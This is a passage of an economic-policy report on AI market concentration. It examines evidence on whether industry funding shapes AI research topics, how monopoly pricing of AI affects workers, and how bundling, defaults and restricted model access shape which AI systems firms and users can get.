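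The cost of closing the gap matters as much as its size. If a rival could match the private data by spending $50 million on licences, annotators and synthetic tasks, any well-funded developer could afford it. If no amount of money were enough, data would be a barrier. Researchers could measure the effect of distribution by adapting the method Allcott and colleagues used, giving randomly chosen people a different default chatbot and counting how many keep it. They could then compare how many customers a company gains from 10 percent more data, from 10 percent more compute, and from being the default.

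## Whether industry money changes what AI researchers study

Companies build nearly all of the best-known AI models but fund only a small part of the published research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies made 87 by themselves and universities made one. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced the funding of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 and found that companies had supported about 10 percent of them, while public and non-profit bodies had supported 51 percent.

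The third step of the claim is that control over money and compute changes what researchers study. Whittaker believes this has happened, but neither count is enough to tell. A university group with company funding might have chosen the same topic with public money, and a group without company funding might still pick topics that companies like.

### Models and new PhDs

Stanford HAI takes its list of notable AI models from Epoch AI, whose staff choose them for their performance, historical importance or number of citations. A small model that solves one hospital's problem is unlikely to qualify. But the list does show who builds the systems that get the most attention. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 models.

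Cost explains much of the gap between companies and universities. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2024) compares the cost of training a large model with American universities' total yearly research spending across all subjects. The model cost about as much as a university in the top 15 percent spent in a year, and roughly a hundred times what the median university spent. A university that cannot afford such a model may still be free to choose what else it studies.

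A 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that companies had built all ten of the largest models and that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went straight into industry (cited in Houssard, 2025, *Towards Industrial Convergence*). These figures show who had the computing power and the staff, but not whether researchers who stayed in universities changed what they studied.

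Hiring has since become a little less one-sided. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and that academia took all of the growth. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post on the survey, gives industry's share as 77 percent in 2022 and 62.75 percent in 2024. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and

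$$122 \times 0.6275 \approx 77$$

so companies hired about as many as before. Stanford HAI describes industry's share as flat, but on these figures it was the number that stayed flat while the share fell.

### The compute divide

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) was the most serious early attempt to show cause and effect. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and treated AlexNet's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest as a shock, since few researchers had expected graphics chips to matter so much. The shock had little effect on conferences in subjects such as software engineering, so they used those conferences to estimate how many papers each kind of organisation would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. This technique is called synthetic control.

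| Organisation | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | 5 fewer |

These changes are large, given that the technology firms averaged only 23 papers a year at each computer-science conference. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence partly to compute, because the firms' papers contained more deep-learning terms than papers from either elite or lower-ranked universities.

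The method assumes that AI conferences would otherwise have developed like the others. But after 2012 companies discovered how much money they could make from AI, and would have hired more researchers and sent more papers to AI conferences even if chips had been free. The shortage of trained staff is another possible cause. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom companies recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

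Their results also show who published, and only indirectly what they studied. A professor at a university ranked 250th may have kept studying the same subject and published in a less prestigious place. If so, the change reduced that professor's influence without altering the research.

### Did the range of topics shrink?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined the topics of AI papers. They first released the study in 2020, and their data end in August of that year, before ChatGPT's release. They picked out the AI papers from an online archive of 1.84 million scientific papers, then used software to group words into topics according to how often the words appear together. After discarding topics that were too general or impossible to interpret, they had more than 550 topics left.

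One of their measures of variety was the HHI, with topics in place of firms, so a lower score meant more variety. Another measure also accounted for how different the topics were from one another. By both measures, variety rose after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to many new problems, and stopped rising around 2017. It may have fallen slightly after that.

Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure Klinger and colleagues used. They drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group so that the larger group would not look more varied because of its size. Companies wrote relatively often about graphics chips, recommender systems and advertising, and universities about medical scans, epidemics and law.

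The difference is much less clear when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them using 18 versions of a statistical model that adjusted for how much each published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 versions, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. The organisations with the narrowest research included Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, along with Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

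Those four universities also worked with companies more than almost any others. The companies may have influenced them, but it is also possible that people who are very good at a popular method want to work on it wherever they are, and that the richest universities and companies compete to hire them.

A narrower range of research is a danger if the dominant method later disappoints. Neural networks were out of fashion for decades, and the field could return to them only because some researchers had kept working on them. But Klinger and colleagues accept that some variety has little value, for instance when academics keep using an old technique because they lack the skills or machines for a better one. Deep-learning models have also become far more capable since 2020, which makes it harder to call the focus on them a mistake.

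Counting papers can also understate the importance of a single project. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two scientists at Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures. The company had conceived, staffed and paid for that research. The project hardly affects an index of topics, but it may do more for medicine than thousands of papers on medical scans.

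### Whether other researchers follow the companies

Companies took part in a minority of the papers that Klinger and colleagues studied, so their own narrow interests could not have narrowed the whole field unless they also influenced what other researchers chose to study. Several researchers have looked for signs of this influence in citations.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared about 72,000 AI papers by university authors, 1,500 by company authors and 3,800 by mixed teams, all published between 2012 and 2021. Company papers received 83.6 citations on average, mixed-team papers 70 and university papers about 17. The study also examined electrical engineering for comparison and found no such gap between companies and universities there.

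A few firms account for most of the gap. The company average falls to 41.3 without Google's papers, and to 24.3 without those of the three companies that published most. Google, Microsoft and Facebook received almost 80 percent of citations to company papers. These figures are among the few results that bear on concentration, because they separate the largest firms from industry as a whole. But they depend on a handful of famous papers. One 2018 paper, in which Google researchers described the language model BERT, had more than 15,000 citations.

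A citation shows that an author used or mentioned a paper, but not that the paper changed the author's plans. Someone who studies medical records, for example, may cite BERT because it processes them well. Färber and Tampakis also describe an earlier study by Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding, who searched 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019 for fashionable terms. The terms appeared in university papers about two years later than in company papers. This delay is closer to evidence of influence, but it would also appear if university and company researchers wanted to study the same things and companies could start sooner.

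### Who pays for the papers

An author's employer may not be the project's funder, so Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 conference papers for company names. In their longer series, companies funded 0.6 percent of papers in 1998, 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. Nearly 60 percent of the company-funded papers were about language or computer vision.

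They also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. These percentages exaggerate the difference. Gnewuch and Ruas took each group's h-index, the largest number $h$ for which $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each, and divided it by the number of papers:

$$\frac{570}{4{,}801} \approx 12\% \qquad \frac{893}{25{,}190} \approx 4\%$$

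A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as a success, while one with public or non-profit funding needed 893. The second threshold was higher partly because that group was larger.

How much this matters depends on how citations are distributed among papers. Suppose that in each group the tenth most cited paper has a tenth as many citations as the first, the hundredth has a hundredth as many, and so on. The h-index then grows with the square root of the group's size. The publicly funded group was 5.2 times as large, so even if its papers were equally successful, its percentage would be lower by a factor of $\sqrt{5.2}$, or about 2.3. The actual factor, before rounding, was about 3.3. Group size could therefore explain most of the gap.

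Median citations give a fairer comparison. The typical company-funded paper had 86 citations, the typical paper with other funding had 44, and the typical unfunded paper had 10. Company-funded papers therefore tend to be cited more, but funding type explains less than 2 percent of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas put the figure at 13.3 percent because they used the correlation of 0.133 without squaring it.

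The paper's other results are smaller than its title suggests. The title describes company-funded research as more insular, meaning more likely to cite other company-funded research. Company-funded papers gave one another a share of their citations only 2 percentage points above the average share that all groups gave them, and publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind by more. Company-funded papers also cited work that was on average about seven weeks newer than the work cited by publicly funded papers.

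The three groups of papers drew on much the same subjects. Ten fields received 77 percent of the citations in company-funded papers, 75 percent in papers with other funding and 72 percent in unfunded papers. If company money had drawn researchers to different topics, these shares would probably differ more. But the shares would also be similar if companies had already influenced the whole field, including researchers they did not fund.

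The data have important gaps. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and a gift of compute or early access to a model may not appear as funding. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, was missing from the database. The series ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it does not cover academic research after the largest language models became products.

### Research on harm and safety

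Companies have the most to gain from influencing research on the harm their products do. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' support for universities with that of the tobacco industry. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, the Abdallas found that 59 percent of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This is a good reason to ask for disclosure, but it does not show that the ties altered any conclusions, and they may be just as common among researchers in other areas of AI.

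Industry money can shift what a field studies even if every researcher is honest and keeps the same topic. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how a company can do this by choosing whom to support. Suppose 50 researchers study how users' behaviour causes harm on a website, 50 study how the website's design causes it, and each writes two papers a year. A company then gives grants to 20 people in the first group, which lets each of them write four. The first group now produces 140 papers a year, while the second still produces 100. The funded researchers are also more likely to win promotion and train students, so the gap may widen. The paper gives the example of fossil-fuel companies that sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, which drew attention to consumers.

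*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a neighbouring field. About 49 percent of the papers it examined had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. There were nearly twice as many papers on the first subject. Selective funding would produce this pattern, though the paper does not present it as proof. Platforms may also find it easier to share data on users' posts than details of their own ranking systems.

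There is less evidence on AI companies' own safety research. Chesterman and Loy, summarising other people's work, report that it favours alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing before release over problems that appear in use, such as bias. Part of the reason may be practical, since a developer can run alignment experiments on its unreleased models but needs a bank's records to study biased lending. A developer that documents bias in a product it already sells may also help people who want to sue it.

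Earlier research found less of a divide. Färber and Tampakis found that companies contributed about 7 percent of all keywords attached to papers and about the same share of those on AI ethics. Hagendorff and Meding found no significant difference in how often company and university papers mentioned social impact. But such counts don't distinguish a paper on making a model's answers more polite from one on whether a company should sell the model at all.

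Outsiders who want to test AI systems face a more direct form of dependence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 projects that evaluated AI for use in Africa. Where evaluators designed a test but did not control the computers, data, funding or model access behind it, they never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as fully independent only if no provider could stop the work. They assessed who could have interfered and did not investigate whether anyone had.

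### What companies no longer publish

The fall in company-funded papers after 2020 may mean that companies cared less about conferences, not that they did less research. Gnewuch and Ruas note that OpenAI put its GPT-4 technical report on its own website. They also suggest that companies were cutting costs, and that the pandemic had made researchers more used to releasing papers online without waiting for a conference.

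Companies have also become less willing to explain how they make their models. In 2020, about half of notable models had open training code. By 2025, developers had withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models on Stanford HAI's list and made it fully open for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

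The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose, shows the same trend. Stanford HAI reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and a commentary from Fudan University reports that it then fell to 40. The fall may overstate the decline in disclosure, because the index's makers added new questions and scored some companies for the first time.

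All the studies of published papers are less reliable because companies keep some of their research secret. A company could publish its work on protein structures, keep its advertising research to itself and appear to have broader interests than it does. Klinger and colleagues expected companies' unpublished research to be more applied than what they publish. If so, company research was even narrower than the study measured.

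Companies also influence the work of academics who take no money from them. A university researcher who wants to know how training data shape a model's behaviour needs to see the data. If the leading companies release only finished models, or only offer access to them over the internet, the researcher has to study an older or smaller open model, or choose a different question. Nobody has measured how many projects researchers have dropped for this reason. Limited access may affect what academics study more than grants do, since companies fund only a tenth of papers but decide what everyone else can learn about the most capable models.

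### Does the money follow the ideas?

Companies could fund popular topics more often even if their money had no influence on what researchers study. Suppose a new method works so well that the number of papers on it grows from 100 to 400 a year. Companies notice and fund 40 of those papers, but none on another topic that stays at 100 a year. The funded topic has quadrupled and the other has not grown, but if the 40 teams would have done the same work without the money, the funding did not cause the difference.

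The history of deep learning partly supports this account. University researchers built AlexNet, and the largest company investments came after it had succeeded. Companies then bought more chips and hired more people, the models improved, and more researchers took up deep learning. By that stage, funding was both responding to research and influencing it, and a correlation cannot separate the two effects.

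AI research may have narrowed toward large-scale methods because they work, in which case a less concentrated industry would not reverse the narrowing. This explanation is consistent with the fact that company-funded and publicly funded papers cover similar subjects, and that the richest universities also have narrow research interests.

Houssard's results suggest that not all AI researchers have adopted industry's way of working. Houssard sampled about 9,300 papers from four areas of AI, along with their code, and compared how teams divided their effort between papers and code. University teams still worked differently from teams with company authors. Mixed teams worked more like companies and had more success with both papers and code. Working with a company may have changed how those academics worked, but companies may also have chosen partners who already worked that way.

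### How to separate cause from choice

Klinger and colleagues propose following researchers who leave universities for companies. Suppose that 40 percent of such a group's papers were about large models in the three years before the move and 60 percent in the three years after. The whole field was moving in the same direction, so the comparison needs similar people who stayed. If their share rose from 40 to 52 percent, the move accounts for

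$$(60 - 40) - (52 - 40) = 8$$

percentage points, and the other 12 would probably have happened anyway.

It is hard to find academics similar enough to those who move to industry to show whether the move changes what they study. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki and colleagues, tracked 60,701 AI researchers, of whom about 8 percent had moved from academia to industry, and suggested that companies may have been picking established or rising stars. A rising star may already be turning towards the topics that companies want. The best comparison would be with people who received the same job offers and declined them. Studies should also check whether the two groups' research topics were already diverging before anyone moved.

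Even a clear result would show only that employees work on what their employers want, which nobody doubts. Academics who stay in universities are a better test of the claim. When a company closes a grant programme for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a fall in its share price, its grantees all lose their funding at once. If the money had influenced their choice of topics, those topics should start to change within a year or two. If it had only paid for work they wanted to do anyway, they should look for other funding and carry on, or publish less on the same subjects.

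Sudden grants of compute would help to separate a sponsor's influence from the effect of the compute itself. Public computing programmes often receive more good applications than they can accept, so they could choose among them by lottery. An ideal experiment would give some winners public machines, give others cloud credits of equal value from a company, and compare both with applicants who got nothing. If, for example, 30 percent of papers by applicants without a grant were then about large models, compared with 50 percent for those with public machines and 55 percent for those with company credits, compute would account for 20 percentage points and the company's involvement for five. If the shares were 30, 35 and 55 percent, the company's involvement would account for most of the difference.

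A funding lottery would not detect selective funding, because a company that supports only people who already agree with it does not change anyone's mind. To detect it, researchers would have to track whole topics rather than individuals, and test whether the numbers of papers, jobs and students in a topic grow faster after a company starts funding it than they do in similar topics the company did not fund.

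None of these comparisons would show that concentration was to blame, since a grant from a small start-up might influence a professor as much as one from Google. Showing that would require comparing academics who get all their company money from one firm with academics who get the same amount from five. If only the first group avoids topics that would embarrass a sponsor, having more sponsors protects researchers. If both groups avoid anything that would embarrass the industry, the profit motive is the likelier cause, and more companies would not help.

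## Whether market power changes how AI is priced and deployed

The fourth step of the claim is that the leading firms' control changes which AI systems people can use, and on what terms. Economists have studied the effects on prices and wages mainly with theoretical models. Contracts, price lists and business surveys give more direct evidence about which products reach people.

### When AI replaces workers at a monopoly price

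*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an input, like oil, that a country buys from a foreign supplier. This assumption suits countries without leading AI developers. It also roughly describes a country where AI profits go to a few shareholders and don't circulate through the rest of the economy.

Suppose preparing a tax return takes $40 worth of an accountant's time and three hours of a clerk's time at $20 an hour. An AI system can do the clerk's part, and running it costs the supplier $10 per return. In the model, a firm either keeps its clerks or replaces them all. Once every firm has replaced them, the clerks look for work elsewhere, perhaps in shops or care homes. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so the clerks' wage falls to $16.

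This fall in clerks' wages limits what the AI supplier can charge. When clerks earned $20 an hour, AI that replaced three hours of their work on a return was worth $60. Firms could now hire clerks to do that work for $48, so the supplier would lose customers if it charged more than that.

| | Before AI | AI priced at cost | AI at the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $40 | $40 | $40 |
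| Clerk or AI | $60 | $10 | $48 |
| Total cost of a return | $100 | $50 | $88 |
| AI supplier's profit per return | None | None | $38 |
| Clerk's hourly wage | $20 | $16 | $16 |
| Clerk's buying power (before AI = 100) | 100 | 92 | 82 |

The last row assumes that tax returns and similar services make up a fifth of household spending, that their prices move in line with costs, and that other prices stay the same. The clerk's buying power, as a fraction of what it was, is then

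$$\frac{0.8}{0.5^{0.2}} \approx 0.92 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.8}{0.88^{0.2}} \approx 0.82$$

Cheap AI makes the clerk 8 percent worse off, because the wage falls by more than the cost of living. The monopoly price adds to the loss by cancelling most of the fall in prices. Athey and Scott Morton call this combination "double harm". Raising the price of AI from $10 to $48 does not lead firms to hire back any clerks. This differs from the usual result in economics, where a higher price for a labour-saving machine helps the workers it competes with, because firms buy fewer machines and hire more people.

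The result depends on the share of household spending that goes to the sector that adopts AI. If that share were half, cheap AI would make the clerk 13 percent better off, and only the monopoly price would do harm. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is about 32 percent. The result also depends on how the rest of the economy combines different kinds of labour. When AI is expensive, the firms that use it sell less and release some accountants. If accountants and clerks work best together, this can raise the demand for clerks and reduce their loss.

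The supplier can also charge each firm an access fee, a fixed sum for using AI at all. This limits the fee it can charge per use. Let $F$ be a firm's other fixed costs, $\phi$ the access fee and $\sigma$ a measure of how readily customers switch between firms. In the example, the highest possible usage fee is

$$88 \times \left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} - 40$$

With no access fee, the maximum usage fee is $48. If $\sigma$ is 5, which implies that firms charge 25 percent above their running costs, an access fee that doubles each firm's fixed costs lowers the maximum usage fee to about $34. The access fee also halves the number of firms the market can support, even before any fall in national income. The loss of variety alone costs households about 3 percent of their real income under Athey and Scott Morton's welfare formula.

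A regulator that capped the usage fee at $34 but not the access fee could therefore push the supplier into charging for access instead. Athey and Scott Morton recommend controlling both fees and helping displaced workers become productive elsewhere, for instance through public spending on teaching and nursing. They acknowledge that limiting profits too tightly could discourage companies from developing better AI. They offer the model as a guide to future research and do not use data to estimate the size of these effects.

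### Whether a high AI price protects workers

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, reach a different conclusion about monopoly. They ask how a company with a monopoly over AI should price it if the company cares about society as well as profit, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. Their starting point is Lerner's rule, which says that a profit-maximising company sets its margin according to how strongly customers react to the price. They add a term $M$ for the company's other aims:

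$$\frac{\text{price} - \text{cost}}{\text{price}} = \frac{M}{\text{elasticity of demand}}$$

The company maximises profit when $M$ is 1 and sells at the cost of providing one more unit when $M$ is 0. Concern for consumers lowers $M$, while a wish to avoid disrupting the labour market raises it.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do the work in each for half of what people cost. If a clerk earns $20 an hour and an AI system can do an hour of the same work for $10, a profit-maximising company would charge about $13.20 at launch. It would raise the price to $15 over the following decades as clerks left the occupation and stopped competing with the system. A company willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy would charge about $11.50 at first and $12 in the end.

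Customers in this model cannot tell AI's work from a person's, so clerks who stay in the job earn whatever AI costs. Their pay starts at $13.20 an hour under the profit-maximising company and $11.50 under the more public-spirited one. The higher price under monopoly therefore protects clerks' wages somewhat, but every customer has to pay it.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a company with market power does the most good by not using it, except perhaps in the first few years. A company that cared only about profit and stable employment would at first charge more than an ordinary monopolist, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers. But protecting low-paid jobs is not a good way to help poor households. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, yet on average they live in households at the 42nd percentile of income.

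Lehr and Restrepo also argue against taxing AI to protect jobs, because a monopolist already restricts the use of AI. This challenges economists such as Acemoglu and Johnson, who want governments to stop favouring machines over workers in the tax system. But the argument weakens as competition increases. When several suppliers have already pushed the price close to cost, there is less to gain from making AI cheaper, and the harm to workers matters more. Average prices have been falling fast, so the case against a tax may not apply to the present market.

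The paper discloses on its first page that Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. If followed, its advice to charge less than the most profitable price would cost Anthropic money, while its advice against taxing AI would save the company money. The formulas and the American wage data are publicly available, so anyone can check either conclusion.

The two papers disagree about displaced workers because they make different assumptions about whether those workers stay in the occupation. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, clerks leave at about 4 percent a year, and those who remain gain from a high AI price. In Athey and Scott Morton's, all of them have already left, and a high AI price only raises the prices of what they buy. If researchers could see whether customers of a widely used AI model hired people again after a sudden price rise, that would help to show which assumption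 is closer to the truth.

Surveys have so far found little displacement for either model to explain. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3 percent said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased and 95.7 percent saw no change. The answers were similar for large and small firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but on average they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three. Such surveys can miss cases where a company uses AI for work it would otherwise have given to new staff or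 freelancers.

There is little evidence on the markups. Closed models cost about ten times as much as comparable open-weight ones, according to the latest figures from Demirer and colleagues. If companies that host open-weight models charge little more than their costs, closed developers' markup on each use may be far higher than the 50 percent in Lehr and Restrepo's long-run case. But closed developers also have to recover training costs, and their models may be better than test scores suggest.

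### What changes when a developer owns the application

Korinek and Vipra name vertical integration as one of two main worries about competition in AI, along with the risk that the market tips towards a single winner. Yet integration can also lower costs. When a developer sells its model to a separate company that builds an application, both add a margin to the price, whereas a merged company has no reason to charge itself a margin on the model.

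In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) weigh this gain against the loss of choice. Their model has one developer, a rival that arrives later, and a "deployer", which adapts a model for users. The following figures come from applying their formulas to the values in their illustrations. The deployer earns $5 each time someone uses its application and pays the developer $2.50 of that. Because it keeps only half the income, it improves the application less than it would if it kept everything. A merger between the developer and the deployer removes the fee, and the application's quality doubles from 3.1 to 6.3 on the model's scale.

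The rival then offers its model for $0.50 per use. An independent deployer can switch, and it can reuse some of what the original developer published about adapting its model, so quality rises to 14.1. The merged company is committed to its own model, so its quality stays at 6.3. Over both periods, users gain 104 units of benefit if the companies remain separate and 39 if they merge.

The answer changes if what a deployer learns from working with a model applies only to that model. Improving the same model then becomes cheaper with experience, while a deployer that switches models has to start again. When this learning is strong enough, the merged company reaches a quality of 13.3 in the second period and users gain 108 units overall, slightly more than without the merger. To measure such learning, Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing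 what it costs each team to adapt that model and a competitor's to new tasks.

Much of the merger's harm in the economic model comes from the assumption that the merged company never uses a rival's AI model. Real companies sometimes do. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, but in September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's models in Copilot, its assistant for office work. Xu and colleagues find that a merger is less harmful, or more beneficial, when the merged company can use a rival's model for part of its work.

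The coding tool Cursor may soon provide a clearer test. Xu and colleagues cite it as a deployer that combines models from several developers. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build. If the tool stopped offering models that its users preferred to Grok, the merger would have had the effect that Xu and colleagues warn about.

### Bundles and default assistants

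Large companies can also promote their AI through products that people already have. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, distinguishes input foreclosure, which denies rivals inputs such as chips, from customer foreclosure, which keeps rivals from reaching buyers. Office software, search engines and phones matter mostly for customer foreclosure.

Google changed what businesses pay for AI by bundling it with its office software. Until January 2025, a business on one common plan paid $12 a month for each employee, plus $20 for each one who used the Gemini assistant. Google then included Gemini for everyone and raised the basic price to $14. A company with 100 employees, ten of whom used Gemini, paid $1,400 a month before and after the change. Companies where more than a tenth of employees used Gemini saved money, while those with a smaller share paid more. The bundle also made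 it harder for rivals to compete, because an assistant priced at $20 a month now has to be worth $20 more than one the customer has already paid for.

Microsoft made a similar change for households that month, adding Copilot to its consumer subscriptions and raising the American price by $3 a month. Existing subscribers could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had hidden this option from about 2.7 million people. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. If customers could easily have switched to other office software, Microsoft would have taken a bigger risk by charging them for something they had not asked for.

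A popular product does not guarantee that people will buy the AI sold alongside it. Microsoft also offers businesses a more capable version of Copilot at extra cost, and by January 2026 it had sold 15 million subscriptions, compared with about 450 million for its business office software. ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot even though OpenAI had no office suite, search engine or phone of its own when it launched.

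Phone makers decide which assistant appears when someone presses a button. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on its phones. In the same court case, an executive of Perplexity, a smaller AI company, testified that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant on new phones but that its contract with Google prevented this. Motorola installed the Perplexity app without making it the default. If the testimony is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence for the fourth step of the claim, because Motorola's new phones would have had a different default assistant if Google had less power over phone makers.

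Defaults matter because some people keep them even though they would like the alternative if they tried it, as the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed. The effect may be weaker for AI assistants, which differ from one another more than search engines do.

Meta had already given its own assistant a prominent place in WhatsApp. In January 2026 it also began to bar general-purpose chatbots from the service's business tools in most countries. ChatGPT left WhatsApp, where OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used it. Meta said such chatbots strained a system built for businesses to talk to their customers. That may be true, but a higher fee could have dealt with the load without removing Meta's competitors.

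Many AI assistants are free, so market power may affect their users in ways that prices do not show. The Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), an interview with the economist Catherine Tucker, considers how subscriptions, advertising and sales to businesses might each affect prices and the cost of switching. Tucker was the discussant for Athey and Scott Morton's paper, which looks only at sales to businesses. A dominant company funded by advertising could show more adverts or collect more personal information instead of charging users.

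### Who may use the strongest models

A developer can also refuse to sell a model to some customers at any price. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was unusually good at attacking software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers obtained a similar tool. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the non-profit Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access.

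The security rationale has some independent support. Epoch AI concluded in June that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. That month Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that redirect some requests to a weaker model. The chosen organisations therefore had a head start of about two months on everyone else.

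It is hard to tell from the list of partners whether commercial interests also played a part. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, and they supply its computing power. They also maintain software that billions of people rely on, so Anthropic would probably have chosen them even if security were its only concern. The Linux Foundation fits the security explanation better, since it looks after free software and has no comparable stake in Anthropic. The applicants Anthropic turned down would be better evidence, particularly any that maintained essential software but competed with its investors.

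More competition might not have given the public a better outcome. A developer with several equally capable rivals would lose sales by holding back a model, and would expect one of them to release something similar anyway. A lead of several months makes it easier to hold a model back, but it also lets one company's managers decide which banks, hospitals and software firms can protect themselves first. The organisations left out cannot get a comparable model from another supplier.

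### Whether AI favours large firms

Large businesses in the United States use AI more than small ones, but the pattern is uneven. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages six Census Bureau surveys up to 4 October 2026. In each, the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in any function in the previous two weeks.

| Number of employees | Share of businesses using AI |
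|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3 percent |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1 percent |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1 percent |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8 percent |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9 percent |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5 percent |
| 250 or more | 40.7 percent |

A business with three employees is about as likely to use AI as one with thirty. AI use becomes clearly more common at around 50 employees, and the gap is growing, since only about 30 percent of businesses in the largest size group used AI in February. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

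AI use varies by industry as well as firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the same survey, found that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in the winter of 2025–26, compared with 18 percent of all firms. Even so, 57 percent of the businesses that had adopted AI used it in no more than three functions. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, younger and more productive firms used AI more, so established companies do not automatically have an advantage.

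Greater use of AI by large firms would matter more if it helped them take business from small ones. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) look for this effect in nearly 90 American industries in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, an incomplete draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They measure adoption by the share of job adverts that list AI skills, then compare industries where that share rose quickly with those where it rose slowly.

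From 2010 to 2018, if an industry's AI share rose by one standard deviation more than another's (a typical gap between industries), its increase in HHI, a measure of market concentration, was also about 30 percent greater. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was less than 1 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Markups rose faster in AI-using industries in both periods, by about 5 percent and 4 percent. These are correlations among publicly listed companies, and the markup is the ratio of sales to direct production costs. If a company uses AI to replace production staff with software that it records as overhead, this ratio will rise even if the company has gained no power over its customers.

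Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which each firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms can spread this cost over more sales, so they adopt first and take customers from smaller firms. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win some customers back. In the model, concentration stops rising when about 15 percent of firms use AI. They infer that concentration should now fall, since about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the date they use. That is only about three percentage points above a turning point that depends on many assumed values, and their simulated economy has an adoption rate of 15.2 percent, almost exactly at the peak. In the October figures, the adoption rate is above 20 percent in every size group, so the prediction should soon be easier to test.

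The fixed cost in this model covers things like training staff and reorganising work, so it would favour large firms even if AI suppliers competed fiercely. A dominant supplier could add to that advantage by charging the access fee that Athey and Scott Morton describe. Developers now sell many models by the token with no large upfront fee, which may help explain why the smallest businesses use AI as often as those ten times their size. Contracts requiring a large minimum payment from every customer would be a warning sign, because small businesses would be the first to drop out.

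## Whether competition law can restrain the leading firms

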